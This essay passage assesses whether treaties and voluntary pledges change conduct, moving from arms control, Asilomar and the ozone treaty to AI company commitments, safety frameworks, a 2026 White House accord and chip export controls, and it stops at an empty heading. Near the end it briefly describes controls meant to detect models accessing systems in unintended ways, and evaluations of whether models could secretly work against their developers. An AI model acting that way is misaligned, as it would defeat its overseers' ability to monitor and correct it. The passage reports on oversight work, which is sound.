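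Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reached a different conclusion from the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. She compares the problem to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. In the raw figures, signatories restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. But much of the improvement came before countries signed. Over roughly the four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF contributed to this pattern because its staff normally urged countries to remove their restrictions before signing.

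On this view, the treaty screens out governments that don't intend to comply, because preparing to sign takes more effort than they are willing to make. Investors can therefore learn something from a signature even if signing doesn't change what the government does next.

Some of the traits that lead a government both to sign and to comply, such as a real commitment to open markets, can't be measured directly. So von Stein estimated three equations together, for which countries sign, which signatories restrict payments, and which non-signatories do. The unexplained parts were related, at least among signatories: countries that signed for reasons the data couldn't explain also restricted payments less than the data would predict. After accounting for this, she estimated that signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year without restrictions.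 By the second year the effect had almost disappeared, whereas the standard method put it at 23 points.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) reply in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may sign because it expects to comply, then face an unforeseen currency crisis, and its signature may deter it from breaking its commitment. They also argue that if governments lifted restrictions because they were planning to sign, the treaty deserves credit for some of the improvement before signature. Von Stein had anticipated this point. She says that governments building a reputation should have kept avoiding restrictions after signing, but restrictions became more common again after the year of signature.

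The statistical objections are more damaging. The model included a marker for every year after a country had signed. Only signatories can have that marker, so it predicts signature perfectly, which makes the model's estimates unreliable. Simmons and Hopkins also ran the model without the correction for hidden selection. The estimated effect rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points in the first year after a country's last restriction, and from 12.9 to 16.4 points in the second. Most of the difference between the two sides' figures therefore came from other choices, mainly how to allow for the passage of time.

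Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching. For each of 66 countries that signed, they looked for a non-signatory that had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years and was similar in other ways. These included openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade agreement, which they took as signs of political will. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the signatories. The year after signing, the signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

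That interval is too wide to show whether the effect is small or very large, and about a third of the signatories had no comparable partner. Matching also assumes that no important difference went unmeasured, as Simmons and Hopkins admit. Both sides find some effect soon after a country lifts its restrictions. They disagree most about the improvement before signature, and finance ministries' own files might settle that better than another regression would. If officials wrote that they were lifting restrictions so that the country could sign, the treaty changed their conduct. When an AI company adopts a safety test shortly before signing a pledge, there is the same question of whether it did so in order to sign.

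### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter in *Science* that asked colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists observed this moratorium.

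About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They said scientists should still not attempt a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

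In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this plan. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, close to an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks and filtered air. They also set three levels of biological containment. At the middle level, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned some experiments, including the release of modified organisms into the environment. A university that broke the rules could lose its NIH money, but private companies did not have to follow them.

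The moratorium is only moderate evidence of influence, because the scientists who called for it were already worried. Berg had put off an experiment with a tumour virus in 1971, three years before the letter. The evidence for the NIH rules is better. Stephen Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) describes the race to copy the gene for human insulin. In 1977 a team in San Francisco destroyed bacteria it had made with a carrier the NIH had not yet certified, then repeated the work. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, because the rules required a P4 laboratory for its work with human DNA. The teams would not have needed to start again or cross the Atlantic if they had already meant to work as the rules required.

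Asilomar became a model of scientific self-restraint because the scientists themselves warned of the dangers before any known accident and accepted delays to their own careers. The field then flourished, and none of the feared epidemics occurred. Organisers held later meetings on climate engineering, in 2010, and AI, in 2017, at the same conference centre.

Historians have been less impressed by Asilomar. The organisers left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people, and one of them, David Baltimore, told the participants so at the start. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues that this narrow agenda turned a question about how society should use a new power into a technical question about laboratory safety, which biologists could answer themselves. In *Remembering the Future* (2015), J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a scholar of science and law, makes the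 related argument that the story of Asilomar has led people to believe that scientists should decide which risks count and that the law can only follow.

Many participants also wanted to keep legislators out. Lawyers at the meeting warned participants about their liability for accidents, and some scientists feared that politicians would impose harsher rules if biologists did not act. Public intervention was a real possibility, since the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months in 1976. In 1977 members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research, but scientists lobbied against them and none became law. Asilomar's overall effect is therefore hard to judge. It made the research more cautious if nobody would otherwise have acted, but it may have led to less restraint overall if Congress would otherwise have passed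 a law that also covered companies.

The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Supporters regard this as a strength, because the rules changed when tests suggested that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Wright gives more weight to commercial competition and political pressure, and says the reassuring evidence was much less informative about risks to laboratory workers. Both accounts could be right. If the early fears were exaggerated, the guidelines changed researchers' conduct a good deal without preventing much harm.

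In February 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar for "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", which marked the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The organisers, who included the historian Luis Campos, put biological weapons on the agenda, along with AI, synthetic cells and organisms designed for use outside the laboratory. They also invited people from well beyond molecular biology. The broader agenda addresses part of the historians' complaint, but it will take years to see whether the discussion changes anyone's research.

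### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and was one of the three governments that held its official documents, but it greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme at about the time it joined. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012), tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, many of them at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise.

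In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson and colleagues mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994). President Boris Yeltsin had already acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible.

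The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so a country with a secret programme could join with little risk of being caught. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a country has such a programme. If 95% of countries without a programme would join, and 80% of countries with one would too, learning that the country is a member lowers the chance only to 8.6%. If inspections were strict enough that only 20% of countries with a programme would join, membership would lower it to 2.3%. Joining is therefore much stronger evidence of compliance when it is difficult for a country that intends to cheat. The IMF encouraged a government to sign only after it had publicly removed its restrictions, whereas a government could join the Convention and keep its laboratories.

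The Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop the Soviet Union, but it may still have restrained other countries. The Soviet case is almost no evidence of how many of them would have built biological weapons without the treaty. The United States is not a clear success for the treaty either, because President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, more than two years before it opened for signature. The treaty mostly recorded what he had already decided, though it may have made his decision harder for later presidents to reverse.

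Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, writes in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991 and found no sign of a programme. This testimony was awkward for him because he had spent his career preparing to match a hidden American effort, so it deserves more weight than an American official's denial. It is some evidence that the United States complied with the treaty, but not that it did so because of the treaty.

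### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 President Kennedy said he saw a possibility that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. More than 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, and only North Korea has withdrawn. Members other than the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. People often credit the treaty with keeping the number below Kennedy's forecast, but the forecast may have been too gloomy.

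The case that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty had a real effect rests partly on inspections. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test. Inspectors helped to expose secret work in North Korea and Iran, which allowed other governments to respond with sanctions or threats. They also missed a great deal, including most of Iraq's programme before 1991 and a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007.

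The political scientist Richard Betts argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an effect of countries' restraint rather than its cause, because the countries that join are the ones that don't want the bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 earlier statistical studies, which didn't settle the matter. Six found that treaty members were less likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

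Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to separate the NPT's effect from existing differences between the countries that joined and those that did not. They built on a method from Lupu (2013), who argues in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* that the treaties a government has already joined provide information about its attitude to joining others. Fuhrmann and Lupu used estimates of these attitudes to help calculate how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in each year. They then paired a member in one year with a non-member that had been about equally likely to join and was similar in other respects, and compared how often the two groups pursued nuclear weapons.

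CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports an estimated 6.65% chance that a country outside the treaty would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year, and a 1.14% chance for a member, about one sixth as much. If the chances were independent from year to year, they would come to about 50% and 11% over ten years. Far fewer than half of the countries outside the treaty tried to build a bomb in the 1970s, so the percentages can't describe a typical country. They make more sense as estimates for a country in which a weapons programme was a serious possibility, and the ratio between them matters more than either figure.

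The most serious objection is that governments hide what they want. The CSIS analysis describes three hypothetical countries: one that never wanted the bomb, one that wanted it but gave in to pressure to join the treaty, and one whose new leaders regret that their predecessors signed. All three look the same in the data, because a government that wants nuclear weapons has strong reason to act like one that doesn't. A country's record on other treaties may show how cooperative it usually is, but not what its generals are planning. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that their measure of preferences is imperfect, but they tested their result and found that a missing factor would have to be quite strong to reverse it.

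The data are also thin. Few countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and historians still disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended. Recoding a handful of cases can change a result. The CSIS analysis nevertheless calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, which seems fair, but expresses doubt that statistics alone can ever settle the question.

Matching may not rule out American pressure as a rival explanation. The Arms Control Association's *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, a review of a book by Rebecca Gibbons, describes how the United States worked to bring Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba into the treaty. If the same pressure would have kept a country from building a bomb without any treaty, part of the treaty's apparent effect is the effect of American policy. The effect of sanctions is also hard to see. A reviewer in an ISSForum roundtable on Nicholas Miller's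 history of American nonproliferation policy notes that leaders anticipate sanctions when they decide whether to pursue the bomb. The threat of sanctions may therefore work best in countries that are never sanctioned.

The comparison could also understate the treaty's effect. Jeffrey Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) finds that members are more likely to comply when few others have broken the rules. He cites Japan, which considered nuclear weapons more than once. If members' restraint also reassures non-members, the non-members in Fuhrmann and Lupu's pairs were less likely to seek nuclear weapons than they would have been without the treaty, and comparing them with members misses that part of its effect.

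The NPT probably prevented some countries from pursuing nuclear weapons, since its inspections gave other governments information they could act on, and the best comparison also suggests that it had this effect. The number of countries it stopped is much less certain.

### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon agreed to phase them out completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

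Newman and colleagues (2009) estimated the benefit of regulation in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* They simulated the atmosphere's chemistry, temperature and winds, with ozone-destroying chemicals increasing by 3% a year. In this "world avoided", 17% of the world's 1980 ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The Antarctic ozone hole lasts all year, a similar collapse spreads to the tropics in the 2050s, and skin-burning radiation more than doubles in the northern summer.

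The model is good evidence of the chemicals' effects, but not of what governments would have done without the Protocol. It assumes that nobody would have regulated CFCs for the rest of the period. The United States, Canada and Sweden had already restricted them in spray cans in the 1970s, and governments are very unlikely to have ignored fast-rising rates of skin cancer until 2065. If they would have acted 10 or 20 years later without the Protocol, it prevented only the harm that the delay would have caused. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (Chipperfield and colleagues, 2015) relies on a weaker assumption because it stops much earlier. It estimates that the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013 without the Protocol.

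Some economists think the Montreal Protocol was easy to agree on. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, argue that the early cuts in CFCs were consistent with what countries would have chosen in their own interest, so the Protocol may have recorded reductions they were already willing to make. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, emphasise the role of DuPont, the largest producer, which began to support international limits in 1986. DuPont was well placed to sell substitutes, which would earn more than CFCs, and a worldwide limit would force its competitors to change too.

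Others reply that substitutes were not ready when governments signed. DuPont had largely stopped its research on them around 1980, when it no longer expected new regulation, and it did not announce a CFC phase-out until March 1988, six months after the signing. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson argues that the prospect of binding limits set off the search for alternatives, which then made stricter limits practical. Electronics firms, for example, found ways to do without CFC solvents much faster than most experts had expected.

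The dates support Parson, at least for the later and deeper cuts. Some chemicals were probably already close to usable, and DuPont's support probably made the first agreement easier. But CFC production in China and India rose for most of the 1990s, while the Protocol still allowed it, and fell after 1999, when their limits began. If substitutes alone had driven the change, developing countries should have switched when the new products reached the market in the early 1990s. China and India had joined only after the members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. The Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, which gave reluctant governments another reason to join.

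These different deadlines offer a way around the problem of selection. Nearly every country eventually joined, so there are few non-members to compare with members. But rich and developing countries had to stop production at different times, and each group's production fell roughly on its own schedule. A general change in technology or public opinion wouldn't easily produce that pattern.

Outsiders can also check the results without relying on government reports. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air thousands of kilometres from the factories, whereas an air sample can't show whether a country has a secret weapons laboratory. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, which should have been falling, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. A year later, Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government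 increased factory inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise.

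## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

Scientists detected the breach of the Montreal Protocol by measuring the air, but most of what AI companies promise to do happens inside the company, where outsiders can't measure it. Companies also choose whether to sign commitments, as states do with treaties, so the same selection effect applies.

It is easy to confirm that a company signed a pledge, because signatures are public. It is much harder to establish that the company kept the pledge, or that it did something it would not otherwise have done. People often confuse these three findings. Supporters tend to treat a signature as proof of the other two, while critics sometimes treat missing documentation as proof that the company broke its pledge.

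### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments remained in place when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether each of the 16 companies had kept its commitments. The White House text didn't define what counted as keeping a commitment, so they turned 30 passages from it into yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator, so leaks and press reports didn't count. Two of the researchers separately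 scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more than the company scores.

| Commitment | Example of what companies promised | Average score |
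|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | Mark audio and images made by AI | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can and can't do | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Support safety research and protect children | 55% |
| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about dangers | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Have testers try to misuse the models | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change | 35% |
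| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Model-weight security | Limit who can reach a model's weights | 17% or 23% |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. This commitment has the lowest average score, but the paper gives that average as both 17% and 23% because it treats Palantir inconsistently. The 17% in the summary counts Palantir as one of 11 companies with a zero, while the detailed results give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%.

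The highest score is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models got the watermarking points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. The scoring was also lenient where the promises were vague. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

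#### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. The July version of the commitments also covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so a company that never built one had promised very little.

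A score of zero is stronger evidence that a company broke its commitment if companies that keep the commitment are likely to publish evidence of it. Suppose we think there is a 70% chance that a company protects its model weights properly. If 40% of companies that do so would publish convincing evidence, and 5% of the others would too, a zero should lower our estimate only to about 60%. Companies that offer rewards for finding flaws are more likely to say so publicly, because the rewards are useless if nobody hears about them. If 95% of these companies would publish the fact, with the other figures unchanged, a zero should lower our estimate to 11%. Eight companies scored zero on third-party reporting of flaws, and those zeros are probably better evidence of inaction than the zeros for model-weight security.

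#### Why a full score would not show influence

Even a company that scored 30 out of 30 might have done all of those things without signing. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a company that sells a model wants people to know what it can do. Some other practices began before the pledge. In 2021, Adobe and Microsoft helped found the main coalition for labelling the origin of digital content. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023.

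Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the high scores reflect which companies were invited and which agreed first.

They recommend that companies report on what they did about each commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed what they did. A score from before the pledge would also help. Suppose a company met 14 of the indicators in June 2023 and 20 at the end of 2024, while similar developers that hadn't signed rose from 10 to 14. The signatory gained six points and the others gained four, so the pledge might account for two. That estimate could be too low if the others copied the signatories, or too high if the signatories were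 improving faster anyway.

The commitment to share information with the government is one of those more likely to have had a real effect. OpenAI and Anthropic scored this point because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. These agreements were new, since the institute didn't exist when the companies signed the commitment. However, the other 14 companies signed the same commitment and have no publicly known agreements of this kind, which suggests that its wording alone didn't lead to the agreements. The creation of the institute, or the two companies' own wish to work with it, may explain them better.

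### Whether the promises last

A company can rewrite a voluntary commitment that it has trouble keeping. Since the 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve developers have published safety frameworks. Each framework describes the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to train or release without further safeguards, and what the company would do if a model had them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one example.

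*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, the threshold for action, the strength of the obligation or the consequence of a test result. Zhu asked whether someone reading only the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, would learn that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction.

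xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. In the other eight, the accounts failed to identify 252 of 392 material changes, or 64%. This is the strict count. It includes 134 changes where the account mentioned the commitment, or its general type, without saying how it had changed. If those count as announced, 30% of the changes were silent.

Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI research "substantially accelerating" from its 2020–2024 rate, and gave a doubling as an example. The next version of its policy compared the rate to "historical rates" instead and dropped the doubling. DeepMind's announcement said it had sharpened its definitions of capability levels, but an outsider would now find it harder to tell when a model had crossed the threshold.

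Zhu found that 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent place. If we include the 173 commitments that developers added, the share falls to 48%, so we can't conclude that the frameworks became weaker overall. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another.

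On the strict count, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient count, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers therefore seem to omit both kinds of change about equally often, but to be vaguer about the weakenings they mention. The vagueness may not be deliberate. The new texts were also public, so anyone willing to take the time could compare them with the old ones.

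The study's main weakness is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, did the first round of coding and the later checks, including for Anthropic's own framework. Two of them recoded a sample of 50 and found strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% from Zhu's codes. The result doesn't depend much on which of these models did the coding, but models from one company may make the same mistakes.

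These revisions make compliance harder to interpret. A company can truthfully report that it follows its safety framework after lowering the standard, and an auditor who reads only the latest version won't notice the change. California and the EU both require developers to explain revisions, but neither requires the list of every changed commitment that Zhu proposes.

#### Anthropic's pause pledge

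In the best-known case of a company weakening a voluntary commitment, Anthropic did so openly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

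Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for the removal. It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, the less careful developers set the pace and the one that paused is less able to do safety research on the most capable models, which could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused. Zhu counts the removal as announced because Anthropic explained it at length. But in its account of the same revision, Anthropic did not mention 27 other material changes, including the end of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

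The argument about competition may well be right, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic dropped this one before it had to pause. Someone who predicted in 2023 that the promise would make Anthropic stop at a dangerous moment was relying on a commitment that the company could withdraw on its own.

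While it lasted, the pledge may still have led Anthropic to prepare safeguards earlier, because the company would otherwise have had to stop. Anthropic's policy may have encouraged other developers to write their own. Companies can also pause without a pledge. OpenAI probably paused in August 2026 more because of its security incident than because of its written framework.

Other developers have also made their caution depend on what their rivals do. Zhu notes that OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and that DeepMind's lets it consider how much risk a model adds beyond the risk from models competitors have already released. Such conditions can work if every developer is careful, but one careless developer could weaken everyone's commitments. A joint pledge by all the leading companies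 might avoid this problem.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. Each company is to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cyber security, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
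2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said "we're going to have it be nice and safe". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more cautiously that the agreement should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended. Both men were predicting, since nobody had yet done anything under the agreement.

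Critics objected mostly to what the Accord leaves out. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall says that the Accord lets companies define safety on their own terms and sets no consequences for breaches. The psychologist Gary Marcus notes that it doesn't mention pacing, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development earlier that month and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. The Accord brought the rivals together, which a promise to pause might require, but its one-page text doesn't include such a promise.

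The Accord's defenders see its lack of detail as an advantage, because detailed rules for a fast-moving technology soon go out of date. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that companies can adapt their controls while independent auditors look for faults before they cause harm. An article in The National Law Review suggests that the Accord could matter most as a model for later legislation, since its signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law. If Congress did so and wouldn't have otherwise, the Accord could have a large indirect effect even if it had no direct effect.

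#### The foreign-investment test

In *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Council on Foreign Relations), Connor Martin judges the Accord by a standard from his previous job as deputy director of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for national security risks. By law, the conditions that the committee imposes on companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

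A measure is effective if it would reduce the risk when companies carry it out. The four layers seem reasonable by this test, since a team that watches for unexpected access to other systems might have caught July's break-ins sooner. But the Accord doesn't say what a company must do if its auditor finds a serious fault just before a launch. Martin adds that the Accord leaves commercial incentives unchanged, and cites a leaked filing that shows Anthropic lost $8 billion on its operations in 2025. A company under such financial pressure will be reluctant to spend money on better safeguards instead of better products.

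In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), however, Aalok Mehta, a policy researcher who used to work for Google, says companies want to be trusted because people are more willing to use products they think are safe. This commercial incentive works best if customers can tell a careful company from a careless one. The Accord doesn't require anyone to publish the audits, so a company that spends heavily on safety may have trouble proving it.

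Some of the promises are easy to verify, such as hiring an auditor or setting up a board committee. It is much harder to verify that a company's controls are "robust", because the Accord doesn't define the word. Tom Wheeler similarly complains in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The Accord can be monitored only if someone keeps checking after the first announcement. The external auditor could do this, but the company chooses the auditor, and the Accord sets no standards for the auditor's qualifications, independence or methods. It also assigns no federal agency to supervise the signatories. The audits could still be very good, but outsiders would have little way to tell.

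Commentators disagree more about whether the Accord is enforceable. Mehta and the Cato Institute point to the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against a company that deceives the public, for instance by breaking a promise. Martin thinks the wording is too weak to compel anyone. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and he says "will" appears only in their promise to meet regularly. But they also wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which sounds much more like a promise.

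The Commission could therefore plausibly act against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor. Weak controls would be harder to challenge, because the company could say it considered them robust. The Cato Institute also worries about arbitrary enforcement, since the Accord sets no limits on what the government may do to a company that falls short. A developer that never signed the Accord has not made these promises, so it cannot be accused of breaking them.

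The Accord does best on effectiveness, only partly passes on verification, and does poorly on monitoring and enforcement. These criteria test its design rather than its influence. The 1974 moratorium on some genetic experiments would have failed on enforcement, but biologists followed it.

### What the signatories have done since

OpenAI has taken some steps that fit the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. OpenAI says assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers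 use, including source code and training data when they are needed for an evaluation.

This is good evidence that OpenAI has started to do what it agreed to in the Accord, but much weaker evidence that the Accord caused this. Nautilus reports that Altman committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators in mid-September, about two weeks before its president, Greg Brockman, signed the Accord.

 

OpenAI had also let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack in the summer, and it announced the new agreements soon after California sued it over that attack and other incidents. ITPro writes that OpenAI admits political pressure forced it to act, but in the statement ITPro quotes, OpenAI says only that the work "also" supports its commitments under the Accord. OpenAI would probably have brought in outside evaluators even without the Accord, though the Accord may have affected the timing or made it harder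 to back out.

On 3 December, administration officials met representatives of the signatories and set deadlines. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

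The dates make compliance with the Accord easier to verify, because an outsider can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is. They don't guarantee the quality of the audits, and none of the deadlines had passed when the companies agreed to them. OpenAI's answer will be weak evidence of the Accord's influence, because OpenAI had already promised to use outside evaluators. The evidence would be much better if a signatory with no such plans before 29 September appointed an auditor, especially if the company had recorded the Accord as its reason.

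## Export controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Companies have to obey these rules whether or not they agree with them, so the controls can't seem more influential than they are because only willing companies took part. Researchers can also estimate how many chips reach China. The controls are therefore probably the best current test of whether a government programme can change the course of AI.

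The controls achieve their purpose only if Chinese developers obtain fewer chips and end up with less computing power, their models are worse as a result, and this makes the United States or its allies safer.

### The aims and the changing rules

American officials gave two main aims for the controls in 2022. In September, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. The Commerce Department's announcement of the rules in October emphasised keeping the technology from China's military and security services. A general lead depends on China's total computing power, but a weapons laboratory might need only a few dozen chips.

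The 2022 rules covered chips at least as capable as the A100, released in 2020 by Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China, and the US government tightened the rules in October 2023. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20, one of these weaker chips. It relented in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the H20.

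On 8 December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, the conditions that followed in January included limiting shipments to China to half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States. According to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026), officials approved the sale of about 880,000 chips, including H200s and a similar chip from AMD.

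*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that an American official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China. The Chinese government was deciding case by case which chips to let in. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, but did not say why. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

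Since 19 November 2026, the United States has also required data centres outside China to have a licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with an exception for American-owned buyers. In early December, Congress was considering two bills that would add controls. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump had suggested he might let China buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years.

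Anyone who says the export controls worked or failed has to specify which version they mean. For example, a Chinese model trained on rented chips in early 2026 is evidence about rules that largely did not restrict renting, but provides little evidence about the rules in force in December 2026.

### How many chips got through

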